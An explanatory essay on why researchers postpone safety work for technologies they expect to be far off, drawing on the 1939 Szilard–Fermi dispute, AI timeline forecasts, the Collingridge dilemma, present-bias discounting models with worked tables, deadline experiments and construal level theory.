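# Why Researchers Put Off Safety Work When a Technology Seems Far Away

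## What it means to put off safety work

Safety work is the research, engineering and rule-making meant to keep a technology from doing serious harm. Researchers who build powerful technologies have often agreed that this work matters but put it off because they expected the dangerous form of the technology to be decades away. Whether they were right to wait is an old question in nuclear physics, chemistry and genetics, and it has more recently divided researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). There are three main explanations for the delay, and more than one can be true. Researchers may undervalue the future, they may judge correctly that early work would be wasted, or their careers and funding may reward delay regardless of when they expect the danger to arrive.

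### Two kinds of caution

In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in the United States, learned that chemists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. He reasoned that if the splitting released extra neutrons, these could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. War with Germany looked close, so he wanted physicists to keep the idea quiet. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had thought of the same possibility and was already discussing it with colleagues. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to urge Fermi to keep it secret.

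According to Szilard's "Reminiscences" in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

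Szilard thought he and Fermi both "wanted to be conservative". To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Szilard does not report disputing Fermi's estimate of 10%. In another recollection, which the physicist Nina Byers quotes in *Fermi and Szilard* (2002), he said the two of them rarely disagreed about science but disagreed from the start about "principles of action".

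Fermi was cautious in prediction, as scientists are when they hold back from an alarming forecast until the evidence is strong. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), define caution this way, as erring towards the less alarming forecast. They suggest that it comes from norms of restraint in science, which lead researchers to ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic conclusion than a dull one. Caution in decision, by contrast, means asking how bad things would be if the unlikely case came true, and what preparing for it would take. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio credits the distinction to Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, and illustrates it with the same two physicists in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023).

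A precaution can be worth taking even when the hazard is unlikely. Suppose the precaution costs C and averts harm worth H if the hazard turns out to be real. If the hazard has probability p, the precaution is worth taking on average when p × H is greater than C. At Fermi's 10% estimate for a chain reaction, it is worth taking whenever the harm it averts is more than ten times its cost.

Fermi could have accepted all this and still refused, because he objected strongly to secrecy. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a historian's account of the affair, reports that the idea repelled him and that he considered publication basic to scientific morality. He also set up an experiment to look for the neutrons, as did Szilard, who found them with Walter Zinn on 3 March after a single afternoon's work. Fermi is therefore an imperfect example of putting off a danger, because he investigated it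 as fast as he could even while resisting one precaution.

### What counts as postponement

A timeline is a person's beliefs about when a technology will arrive, usually stated as a single year. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), argues that a timeline should be a spread of probabilities over many years. His own timeline is for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and to double the pace of scientific and technological progress. The timeline's median is 2038, and its middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away. "Decades away" can therefore be an honest summary of a timeline that also gives a 10% chance to the next few years, and a person who plans only for the summary ignores that chance.

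Timelines can also change quickly. On 21 December 1938 Szilard, who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea because he could not make the process work. He cancelled the letter by telegram on 26 January 1939.

Postponement here means accepting that a hazard is real and important but leaving work on it for later. From outside, it looks the same as several other attitudes that also lead to no safety work. One is denial, of which the computer scientist Stuart Russell collects examples in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), including the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He separately addresses the claim that superintelligence is too far off to worry about, and answers it differently. Another attitude is not having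 thought about the hazard, which is how Bengio describes most of his career. Still other people have thought about the hazard and consider it minor, however soon it might arrive.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar distinction in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Before ChatGPT, she writes, people who thought advanced AI was a long way off might dismiss its problems for good as "science fiction", or they might put them in "the later bucket". Only the second is postponement. A person's reaction to learning that the technology will arrive in two years can help distinguish the two attitudes. Someone who was postponing safety work should want to start it, while someone who thinks the hazard is impossible or trivial still has no reason to.

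The same distinction is familiar from climate politics. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) list twelve arguments for doing little about climate change without denying it. The closest to the case for putting off AI safety work is technological optimism, the belief that future inventions will soon bring emissions down. They openly offer the list as a guide to countering these arguments, but they acknowledge that the arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith.

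The last term is lead time, the time from the start of safety work until it can protect anyone. Russell's example is an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start building a defence, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take. When to start therefore depends on both the lead time and the date of the hazard, so a distant date alone does not show that the work can wait.

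### The argument for waiting

Laid out in full, the case for postponement has five premises.

1. The hazard is far off. (About dates.)
2. The dangerous system will differ from today's systems. (Not about dates, though people often infer it from premise 1.)
3. Safety work done now would not carry over to that system. (Not about dates.)
4. There will be time to do the work later. (About dates, and also about lead time.)
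5. Present problems deserve the effort more. (Not about dates.)

The economist Robin Hanson makes the strongest version of this case in *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), a review of Russell's book on controlling AI. He relies mostly on premises 2 and 3. He argues that we are very far from knowing even roughly how distant future AI systems will be organised. They might consist of many small services, none with a wide scope of action. Engineers have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent particular failures, and he sees no reason to do otherwise here. He also rejects the asteroid comparison, because an asteroid is a known object on a known path, while the warning about AI is that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us at some future time. He likens it to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500. In such cases, he advises collecting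 general resources and waiting until we know more.

Russell wanted the whole field to stop building machines that optimise fixed objectives, and Hanson thought the evidence was far too weak to justify such a large change. It takes less evidence to justify paying a few people to look into the problem.

A far-off hazard can still need immediate work if the lead time is long, so premise 1 supports waiting only in combination with premise 4. Premise 4 shows only that it is safe to wait. To show that waiting is better than starting now, one must also argue that the work would be useless now (premise 3) or that the same people could do more good elsewhere (premise 5). If the timeline shortens, premise 1 fails and premise 4 weakens, but a researcher with independent grounds for premise 3 or 5 can keep waiting without inconsistency. A researcher who believed premise 2 only because the hazard was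 far off no longer has a reason to believe it.

The events of 1939 and 1940 were a small test of premises 2 and 3. Fermi, Niels Bohr and the French physicists around Frédéric Joliot all thought an atomic bomb unlikely for many years, if ever. Weart judges that they were entirely correct about the kind of bomb physicists then imagined, which would have used tons of natural uranium. They had not considered a bomb made from the rare isotope uranium-235, or from plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered. Premise 2 was true, because the dangerous device differed from the one they had imagined. But that difference also made it arrive sooner, which is not what people usually take premise 2 to imply.

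Premise 3 fared worse. Szilard's main proposal was an agreement to circulate sensitive results privately among laboratories outside the dictatorships. He first suggested it in 1935, when the mechanisms he had in mind for a chain reaction could not have worked. In 1939 he and his friends added that authors should still send papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, while the journals delayed printing them. The attempt collapsed that April when the French declined to join. But in June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to adopt a similar scheme, which worked as well for plutonium as it would have for anything Szilard had imagined in 1935. Safety research on a particular mechanism may well depend on a technology's design in a way that an agreement about publishing does not, so this case is weak evidence about whether other early work would carry over.

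### Three explanations and what they predict

Someone who accepts all five premises may have good reasons or may be rationalising, and it is impossible to tell which from the premises alone. But the three explanations make different predictions about what happens when forecasts suddenly shorten.

If the cause is bias, people neglected the hazard more than their uncertainty about it justified, because it lay in the future. Their concern should then depend on how near the hazard feels. It should jump when the expected date moves closer, even if nobody has learned anything new about which safety work would help, and many people should say afterwards that they ought to have started sooner. If the bias is to give extra weight to effort they must make today, people may keep putting off the start even when the deadline is close.

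If people put off safety work out of sound judgement, because doing it early would have been wasteful, we would expect them to start once it is no longer wasteful. That may be when the design becomes clear rather than when the forecast changes. We would also expect them to be able to say beforehand what would make them begin. They would have no reason to regret waiting, and they would put their effort into work that the new information has made possible.

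If researchers delay safety work because it earns them no publications, money or lead over rivals, a shorter timeline could leave their behaviour almost unchanged. It would not change those incentives, and it may intensify the competition. Researchers would probably find new reasons for delay once they could no longer say "it is too far off". Their behaviour would probably change when rewards or rules changed, regardless of the forecasts.

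The physicists of 1939 showed signs of more than one of these. Joliot's group objected to secrecy on principle and doubted that every laboratory would keep to an agreement. They also feared that rivals would eclipse them if they held back, and that they might struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power if they weren't first. Szilard came to see the problem in these terms too, and later suggested to the American government's uranium committee that young physicists who gave up publication should be paid extra. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed such censorship six months earlier. He gave the war as his reason for accepting it, and did not mention a new estimate of when a bomb might arrive.

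That last example shows a problem with the whole test. News that shortens forecasts also tends to bring in money and make it respectable to worry, so a rush into safety work after a breakthrough fits all three explanations to some degree. The explanations are easier to tell apart by looking at who started first, what they then worked on, and whether they had named their conditions in advance.

### The Collingridge dilemma

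Szilard had predicted in 1935 that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described much the same worry as a general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent," he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

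A young technology is still changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that its effects become visible only as people build it into products, deploy it and scale it up. The same process makes the technology hard to change, because firms invest in it, other systems come to rely on it, and competitors improve the established design instead of exploring alternatives. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

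The dilemma gives some support to each side of the argument about waiting. Its first half is close to premises 2 and 3, since people who cannot foresee the harm will struggle to do useful work against it. Its second half contradicts premise 4, because there may be many years left but little freedom to use them. Ord similarly argues that uncertainty over dates in AI is unlikely to resolve until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will remain.

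Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies that they could correct after a mistake, rather than try harder to predict. That meant keeping several technical options open, preferring small units to huge ones, avoiding large sunk costs, and keeping down what he called control cost, the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves wrong. These measures need no detailed forecast of the harm, so premise 3 does not apply to them. As Genus and Stirling note, he said little about who should have a say in such decisions or how they could influence them against opposition from powerful interests. His approach also relies on someone discovering the mistake while a remedy is still possible, which is a big assumption for a hazard whose first serious accident could leave no chance to correct it.

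### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers the whole question. Experiments on how people discount the future, or on how distant events feel to them, can isolate a cause because the experimenter varies only the delay. But most subjects are students or members of the public making small choices for themselves. An expert deciding what a laboratory should study has more knowledge, a professional reputation to protect and colleagues who will argue back. The experiments show that a bias exists and could affect experts, but they don't show how much of any real delay in safety work it explains.

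Case histories involve the right people facing real stakes. But historians write mostly about hazards that turned out to be real, and seldom about scares that careful people rightly ignored, so a collection of cases will make waiting look worse than it was. The memories behind these histories can also be unreliable. The story of Fermi's "Nuts!" comes from Szilard, who told it years later and had been on the other side of the argument.

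AI researchers' statements about waiting show which premises they relied on, or at least were willing to defend in public, but are weak evidence of their motives. Lamb and colleagues decline to infer motives from the arguments they catalogue, and the same caution makes sense with AI researchers, including those who have changed their minds and now explain their earlier views. Surveys reach many more people and date each answer, so they can show whether concern rose as forecasts shortened. But they record opinions, and a researcher who says safety deserves more work may not be doing any.

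Formal models of when to start safety work help determine whether waiting could be right for someone who weighs the future properly, and under what assumptions about lead time and wasted effort. They cannot show that any actual researcher waited for those reasons. The record of early AI safety work is most relevant to premise 3, since one can check which early ideas people later used. But it includes only the work people chose to do, and a larger or better-funded effort might have produced something else.

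## How discounting the future leads to delay

People may put off safety work because they undervalue the future. Economists and psychologists study discounting, which means giving a cost or benefit less weight the further away it is. Discounting can be reasonable, since a reward due next year may never arrive, or the person waiting for it may die first. It becomes a problem when it leads people to make plans that they later abandon even though nothing unexpected has happened.

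The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who plans how to spread spending over many years and can revise the plan at any time. He showed that even if everything goes as expected, the person can be relied on to keep to the plan only if they discount at a constant rate, so that each extra year of delay removes the same proportion of an outcome's weight. With any other pattern, the plan that looks best will generally change as time passes.

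People's priorities can change as time passes because the weight they give an outcome depends on how far away it is. Strotz gave the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If he looks forward to it because that is his birthday, it matters as much to him in January as in August. If he discounts it for being months away, it gains weight as September approaches and may overtake things he had ranked above it.

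### Three formulas

Let A be the value of an outcome when it happens, D the delay in years, and V its value today. Exponential discounting is Strotz's constant rate:

V = A × δ^D

Here δ (delta) is the fraction of its weight that an outcome keeps each year. If δ is 0.8, the outcome keeps 80% after one year, 64% after two and 51% after three.

Psychologists who studied impulsiveness favoured a different curve. One was George Ainslie, whose early work on self-control used pigeons. In hyperbolic discounting,

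V = A/(1 + kD)

where a larger k means steeper discounting. If k is 0.25 a year, an outcome also keeps 80% of its weight after one year, but it keeps 67% after two years and 57% after three. The first year of delay removes a fifth of the weight, while the tenth removes only about 7% of what is left.

Economists mostly use a simpler formula, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968. David Laibson made it popular in the 1990s. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), used it to explain why people might want savings that they cannot quickly turn into cash, since this keeps them from spending on impulse. If u₀ is how well things go for a person now, u₁ how well they go in the next period, and so on, the value today of the whole stream is

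u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The new term, β (beta), represents present bias. It is a fraction that reduces the weight of everything after the present, and it applies once, however long the delay. If β is 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting. Laibson called his version hyperbolic because, like the hyperbola, it drops steeply at first and then more gently. In a lecture, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Laibson (2010) illustrated this pattern with a discount of about 50% between now and the next period and about 5% between each later period and the next.

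### How preferences reverse

People with present bias can be impatient about today even when they are patient about the future. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999), an economic analysis of procrastination, gives the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. But when 1 April came, most people would be inclined to put the work off, even though it would mean an extra hour.

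With δ at 1, the formula gives this result whenever β is below 7/8. In February both dates lie in the future, so the formula multiplies both seven hours and eight hours by β, and the person prefers the shorter job. On 1 April the seven hours count in full, but the eight hours count as 8β, which is less than seven, so the person puts the work off.

Hyperbolic discounting produces the same kind of reversal. If k is 0.25, 100 units of benefit in ten years are worth about 29 today and 150 units in thirteen years are worth about 35, so the person plans to wait for the larger benefit. Ten years later, the 100 units are available immediately, while the 150 are still three years away and worth only about 86. The person's preference switches when the smaller benefit is two years away. An exponential discounter never switches, because the three-year gap reduces the value of the later benefit by the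 same proportion whenever it begins.

### A safety project that never starts

The same arithmetic leads to procrastination when a task takes effort now and brings benefits later. Suppose a researcher is considering a safety project that takes 10 units of effort in the year it is done. The later benefit is worth 30 units if the researcher starts now, but shrinks by 3 for each year of delay. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so the researcher has present bias but no other discounting.

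Starting now is worth −10 + 0.5 × 30 = 5. Starting next year is worth 0.5 × (27 − 10) = 8.5, because from today's standpoint next year's effort also counts for half. The researcher therefore sincerely plans to start next year. But when next year comes, the effort is immediate and counts in full, so the same comparison favors waiting another year.

| Years already lost | Benefit if started now | Value of starting now | Value of starting next year |
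|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 27 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 18 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 15 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 12 | −4 | −0.5 |

In this example, the researcher thinks the project is worth doing in every year before year six, counting the first year as zero, but keeps putting it off. In year six, even starting the next year no longer looks worthwhile, and the researcher gives up. Without present bias (β = 1), starting at once would have been worth 20 and waiting a year 17, so the researcher would have begun immediately.

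A weaker bias can also cause delay. Waiting a year postpones 10 units of effort and loses 3 units of future benefit, so waiting looks better to anyone whose β is below 10/13, or about 0.77.

A much smaller present bias is enough to cause delay if the researcher decides week by week and all the effort falls in a single week, as when writing a grant proposal. Waiting a week loses only about 0.06 units of benefit, so a researcher with a β of 0.99 will put the work off every week for more than six years, until it is no longer worth doing. If the effort is spread evenly over a year, the threshold goes back to 0.77. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that when the burden of a task is immediate, an arbitrarily small present bias can severely harm people who do not foresee their own delay.

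### People who foresee their own delay

O'Donoghue and Rabin call people like the researcher in the table naive, because each year the researcher expects to be less biased the next year. A sophisticated researcher has the same bias but knows it will persist, and so can work backwards from later years. They would refuse to start in year four or later, because starting then would be worth less than nothing to them at the time. In year three they would therefore start, knowing that they never would if they waited. So in the first year they are choosing between starting now, worth 5, and starting in year three, worth 0.5 × (21 − 10) = 5.5. They wait until year three and end up with a project whose full value is 11, compared with 20 for starting at once and nothing for the naive researcher.

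In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film to do it. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. A person without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. With β at one half, a naive person puts it off until the last Saturday and misses the best film, while a sophisticated person writes it on the second.

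Foresight can also make people start too early. In another of their examples, a student has a weekend to write a paper and would do best to write it on Saturday. A sophisticated student knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, the worst of the options, so they write a poorer paper on Friday night. Someone who starts safety work too early may likewise be guarding against the risk that they would otherwise never start.

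In the first year of the safety project, a sophisticated researcher would gladly sign a binding contract to begin the following year, because that is worth 8.5 to them and the alternatives are worth 5 and 5.5. A naive researcher would see no need for the contract. Strotz called the tendency to leave unpleasant tasks until tomorrow the "mañana effect" and thought people would often pay to bind themselves against it. He thought they did not do so more often because they were uncertain about what they would later want and what opportunities they would have, which makes it valuable to keep options open. A laboratory faces the same difficulty if it commits itself now to a particular programme of safety research in five years' time. It could reserve the money and staff without fixing the topic, but it would then have to resist using them for something else.

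### Hazards thirty years away

The discounting formulas give little support to the popular idea that hyperbolic discounting explains why people seem indifferent to distant dangers. This table shows how much weight a future harm keeps under each formula. The exponential and hyperbolic curves match at one year.

| Delay | Exponential (δ = 0.8) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.25) | Present bias (β = 0.5, δ = 1) |
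|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 years | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| 10 years | 11% | 29% | 50% |
| 30 years | 0.1% | 12% | 50% |

At thirty years, the hyperbolic discounter gives the harm about a hundred times as much weight as the exponential discounter does. The gap depends on where the two curves match, but even if they match at ten years instead, the exponential discounter gives the harm only about 2% of its undiscounted weight at thirty years.

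These weights raise the threshold in the earlier calculation about precautions. At Fermi's 10% estimate, without discounting, a precaution was worth taking if the harm it averted was more than ten times its cost. If the harm is thirty years away, it must be about 85 times the cost for the hyperbolic discounter, and about 8,000 times for the exponential discounter. A small research programme against a hazard that could kill millions of people would easily pass the undiscounted test.

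A hyperbolic discounter cares more about remote events than someone who starts with the same discount rate and keeps it constant. Someone who discounts at a steady 3% a year still gives the distant harm 40% of its weight after thirty years. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.25 gives it less weight than that, because 0.25 is a steep initial rate.

The theory is therefore better at explaining why people postpone work they intend to do than why they don't care about a hazard. People who don't care may think the danger is unlikely, or it may feel unreal to them because it is far off. Construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly, deals with the second possibility.

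A jump in concern after a forecast shortens would not be evidence for hyperbolic discounting in particular, either. If the expected date moves from thirty years away to five, the weight given to the harm rises almost fourfold on the hyperbola and more than 250-fold on the exponential curve. With present bias alone, the weight does not change.

### When hyperbolic discounting is reasonable

Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that a sensible person could discount future rewards hyperbolically. His argument, which Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting*, starts from the risk that something will destroy a promised reward before it arrives. A reward with a 60% chance of arriving is worth 60% of its full value today.

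If the risk is constant, at a known rate of λ (lambda) per year, the chance of surviving D years is e^(−λD). This is exponential discounting. But people seldom know the rate. Suppose someone thinks low rates more likely than high ones, and describes this belief by an exponential distribution whose average is k. To find the reward's overall chance of surviving, they must average the survival curves for every possible rate, giving each curve its probability:

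∫₀^∞ e^(−λD) × (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kD)

This is exactly the hyperbolic formula. The curve flattens because rewards are lost early when the rate is high. If a reward has lasted ten years, the rate is probably low, so the reward will probably last an eleventh.

Sozou's argument makes the shape of the curve reasonable, but not the reversals. In the earlier example, a person chooses between 100 in ten years and 150 in thirteen, with k at 0.25. If both rewards face the same risk and still exist after ten years, the person should lower their estimate of the average risk from 25% a year to about 7%. The larger reward then has an 82% chance of surviving three more years. This makes it worth about 124, which is more than 100, so the person waits, as planned. Someone who takes the 100 either has failed to update their estimate or is impatient for some other reason.

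Similar reasoning could apply to safety research. A researcher may not know how fast today's results will go out of date, since changes in the technology might make them useless in two years or leave them useful for fifty. If the average rate is 25% a year and the uncertainty has the form Sozou assumed, a result has a 12% chance of still being useful in thirty years. A researcher who gives it 12% of its full weight for that reason is making a judgement about premise 3 of the case for waiting, that early work will not carry over, and is not biased. The researcher would be showing bias if they planned to start in 2030 and then put the work off again that year without having learned anything new.

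### Experiments with money and with work

In *The Globalizability of Temporal Discounting* (2022), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between sums of money at different times, with amounts adapted to local currencies and living standards. They used several measures of discounting, tested for five departures from the standard exponential model, and found these departures at consistent rates around the world. People on lower incomes did not differ significantly from others, although inequality and people's wider financial circumstances were clearly correlated with their choices.

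*Economic Inequality and Instability Impacts Long-Term Decision-Making Around the World*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, includes a sample question about whether you would rather have $500 today or $550 in twelve months. On the hyperbolic formula, anyone who takes the $500 has a k above 0.1. Living in a stable and more equal economy made people less likely to prefer the immediate money. That could be because people in unstable economies have good reason to doubt a promise of money next year, which is again Sozou's argument. These choices alone can't show whether a person is biased or merely careful.

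Money is also an awkward way to measure present bias. Someone with savings or a credit card can spend $50 today whether the experimenter pays now or next month, so the payment date may have little effect on when they enjoy the money. Effort is much harder to borrow. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, therefore tracked people's choices about real work over time and ran a companion study with money. They found very little inconsistency in the choices about money and considerably more in those about work. People who showed more present bias over work were also more likely to want a binding commitment, as the theory predicts for people who are aware of their bias.

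Later evidence makes the contrast between work and money less certain. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used the same method, in which people divide a budget of money or work between an earlier and a later date. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied a great deal between studies, mainly because of the type of reward. The analysis also found signs that researchers had modestly over-reported present bias, and correcting for this weakened the difference between types of reward.

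A recent experiment suggests that the usual methods may also understate present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks. They made some of the choices two days before the work and others just before it began. Present bias was far greater when a choice was certain to take effect. In many experiments, the experimenter carries out only one of a participant's choices, picked at random, so no single choice is certain to count. The effort of starting a safety project is immediate and certain, so it may be the kind of effort people are keenest to avoid.

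The naive and sophisticated researchers fared so differently that how well people foresee their delay matters as much as the delay itself. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) measured both in an online experiment with real tasks. Present bias led participants to choose 14% fewer tasks. They had predicted a 10% reduction, so on average they underestimated their bias but were closer to sophisticated than to naive. However, the tasks were small and the wait was short, and people may be worse at predicting what they will do in five years.

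### Deadlines

If people know that they procrastinate, deadlines ought to help. For more than twenty years the standard evidence for this was an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002) reported that sixty people had three weeks to proofread three documents, each with a hundred errors. Some had weekly deadlines, some set their own, and the rest had only the final one. Those with weekly deadlines supposedly made 136 corrections on average and those with only the final deadline made 71, with the people who set their own in between.

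The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who check published data, had just examined the files. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), they point out that the supposed effect of deadlines on proofreading was larger than the effect of sex on height. Of the twenty people with only a final deadline, eighteen had a "twin" who made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three documents. The three researchers concluded that the results came from fabrication or severe tampering, and say that, as far as they know, Wertenbroch never had access to the data. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that he could not answer the questions about them from his records or memory.

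A new version of the experiment had already failed to find the effect. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, recruited 124 people and doubled the payments to 20 cents for each error found, with a penalty of $2 for each day late. The type of deadline made no detectable difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Many never handed in their work. Even the group with evenly spaced deadlines, which submitted the most, handed in only 52% of the documents.

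One finding that did hold up is that most people who were free to set their own deadlines chose binding ones. About 93% set one for each of the first two documents and 89% did for the third. These deadlines fell roughly twelve, eight and four days before the end. A person without present bias has no reason to set a binding deadline, since it only adds a risk of penalties. Some participants may have taken the offer of a deadline as a hint that they should set one. The result still fits the idea that people know they procrastinate and want help, but it is not evidence that the deadlines help.

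In other experiments, deadlines have made things worse. Hyndman and Bisin describe one in which Burger and colleagues (2011) offered people $95 to log 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could schedule the hours freely, but only about 40% did when they had to log around twelve hours in each of the first four weeks. In an earlier experiment by Hyndman and Bisin, where late work wasn't allowed, people left each task until shortly before it was due, found it harder than they had expected and ran out of time.

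People may misjudge a task in this way even after being told how big it is. Salvador (2026), in *People may put off work after forgetting how demanding it will be*, reports an online experiment in which some participants received unwelcome news about the size of a task. Unless the experimenters reminded them of the news, these participants were more likely to believe later that the task would be easy, and those who believed this did less of the work early on. If something similar happens over years, researchers who once thought that a safety problem would take ten years to solve might come to remember it as a smaller job. Premise 4, that there will be time later, would then look stronger than it was.

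A forecast that a dangerous technology will arrive sooner is a little like a deadline set by someone else. Hyndman and Bisin found that intermediate deadlines get people to finish tasks earlier but don't improve their overall performance. By analogy, a shorter timeline might lead researchers to start safety work earlier but still leave much of it unfinished. The analogy is loose, because people proofreading meaningless text for 20 cents an error lose little by quitting.

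### From chores to research topics

Most researchers who put off safety work were working hard on something else, which present bias does not explain well. Suppose two projects each take 10 units of effort this year, and the safety project brings a later benefit of 30 while the other brings 25. If β, the weight given to later benefits, is 0.5, the projects are worth 5 and 2.5 after subtracting the effort, so a present-biased researcher still prefers the safety project. A lower β might lead them to do neither, but it wouldn't make them prefer the other project.

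Present bias changes the choice of topic only if the projects differ in the effort they require or the rewards they offer now. Suppose the other project uses familiar methods, takes only 4 units of effort, and brings a later benefit of 20. A patient researcher still prefers the safety project, by 20 to 16, but a researcher with β at 0.5 prefers the familiar one, by 6 to 5. The same can happen if one topic is more fun to work on. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that people with present bias do things too soon when the reward is immediate and the drawbacks come later, so the bias that delays a tedious safety study could also hurry along an exciting experiment. If the attraction is a publication next year rather than pleasure today, a researcher with a steep exponential or hyperbolic discount will prefer it to a benefit decades away. An employer who rewards only publications would also favour it,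 so it is hard to tell whether bias or incentives explain a working scientist's choice.

The experiments also measure how people treat their own future money and effort, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous technology would fall on others. Someone who gives strangers a tenth of the weight they give themselves would count 30 units of benefit to strangers as 3, so they would never spend 10 units of effort to provide it, even if they didn't discount the future. An observer who saw only that the safety work wasn't being done could easily mistake this for procrastination.

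Participants also rarely learn anything by waiting that would make their task easier, whereas research can get easier, for instance because someone invents a better tool or the design of the technology becomes clear. This was part of Hanson's reason for waiting. Hyndman and Bisin note that when a task is more burdensome at some times than at others, even people with no present bias will wait for a good moment, and may never finish if none comes.

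Suppose that waiting a year would halve the effort of the original safety project, from 10 to 5. For a patient researcher, starting at once is worth 20 and waiting is now worth 22. Patient and present-biased researchers therefore both wait, and an observer could not yet tell them apart. A year later, the patient researcher starts, because delaying again would reduce the project's value from 22 to 19. A naive present-biased researcher with β at 0.5 puts it off again, because starting is worth 8.5 to them and waiting another year is worth 9.5.

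## Experiments on psychological distance

Construal level theory holds that the farther away something seems, the more abstractly people think about it. This has been suggested as a reason why a serious hazard might leave people unmoved, which present bias does not explain. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope published early experiments on the idea in 1998, when it covered only distance in time. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) extended it to four kinds of distance: in time, in space, between oneself and others, and between the real and the merely possible. A researcher who expects dangerous AI in 2060 may find it distant in several of these ways, since it is decades off, might never happen and would mostly affect strangers.

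Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year beforehand, a guest is likely to think of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a recent defence of the theory, attributes this difference to abstract features changing less over distance. For example, the wedding will still be a celebration even if the guest changes hotels.

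Psychologists mostly measure abstraction with a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form. It lists everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each, one about how people do it and one about why. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Psychologists take more "why" choices as a sign of more abstract thinking.

Liberman and Trope gave 19 of these items to 32 people in 1998. Some imagined doing the activities tomorrow and the others next year. The "next year" group chose more abstract descriptions, with an effect size (d) of 0.92. An effect size of this kind is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.92 means a random person from the "next year" group would choose more abstract descriptions than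 a random person from the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time.

Liberman and Trope also argued that distance shifts attention from feasibility (how hard something is to do) to desirability (how good the result would be). In another of their experiments, students choosing between coursework assignments cared more about how interesting an assignment was when the work was weeks away, and more about how easy it was when the work was close. People may therefore agree to a demanding project a year ahead and regret it when the time comes. Hyperbolic discounting predicts similar regrets, but explains them by how much weight people give to drawbacks and benefits rather than by which ones they notice.

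### From distance to delay

The theory needs some help to explain why researchers neglect safety work. The full argument would go like this:

1. Researchers expect the hazard to arrive in several decades, so it feels distant.
2. Because it feels distant, they think about it abstractly, as "the safety problem" and not as particular failures of particular machines.
3. Thinking abstractly makes them less concerned, or less able to see what they could do.
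4. They therefore do less safety work than they would if they pictured the same hazard, at the same date, in concrete terms.

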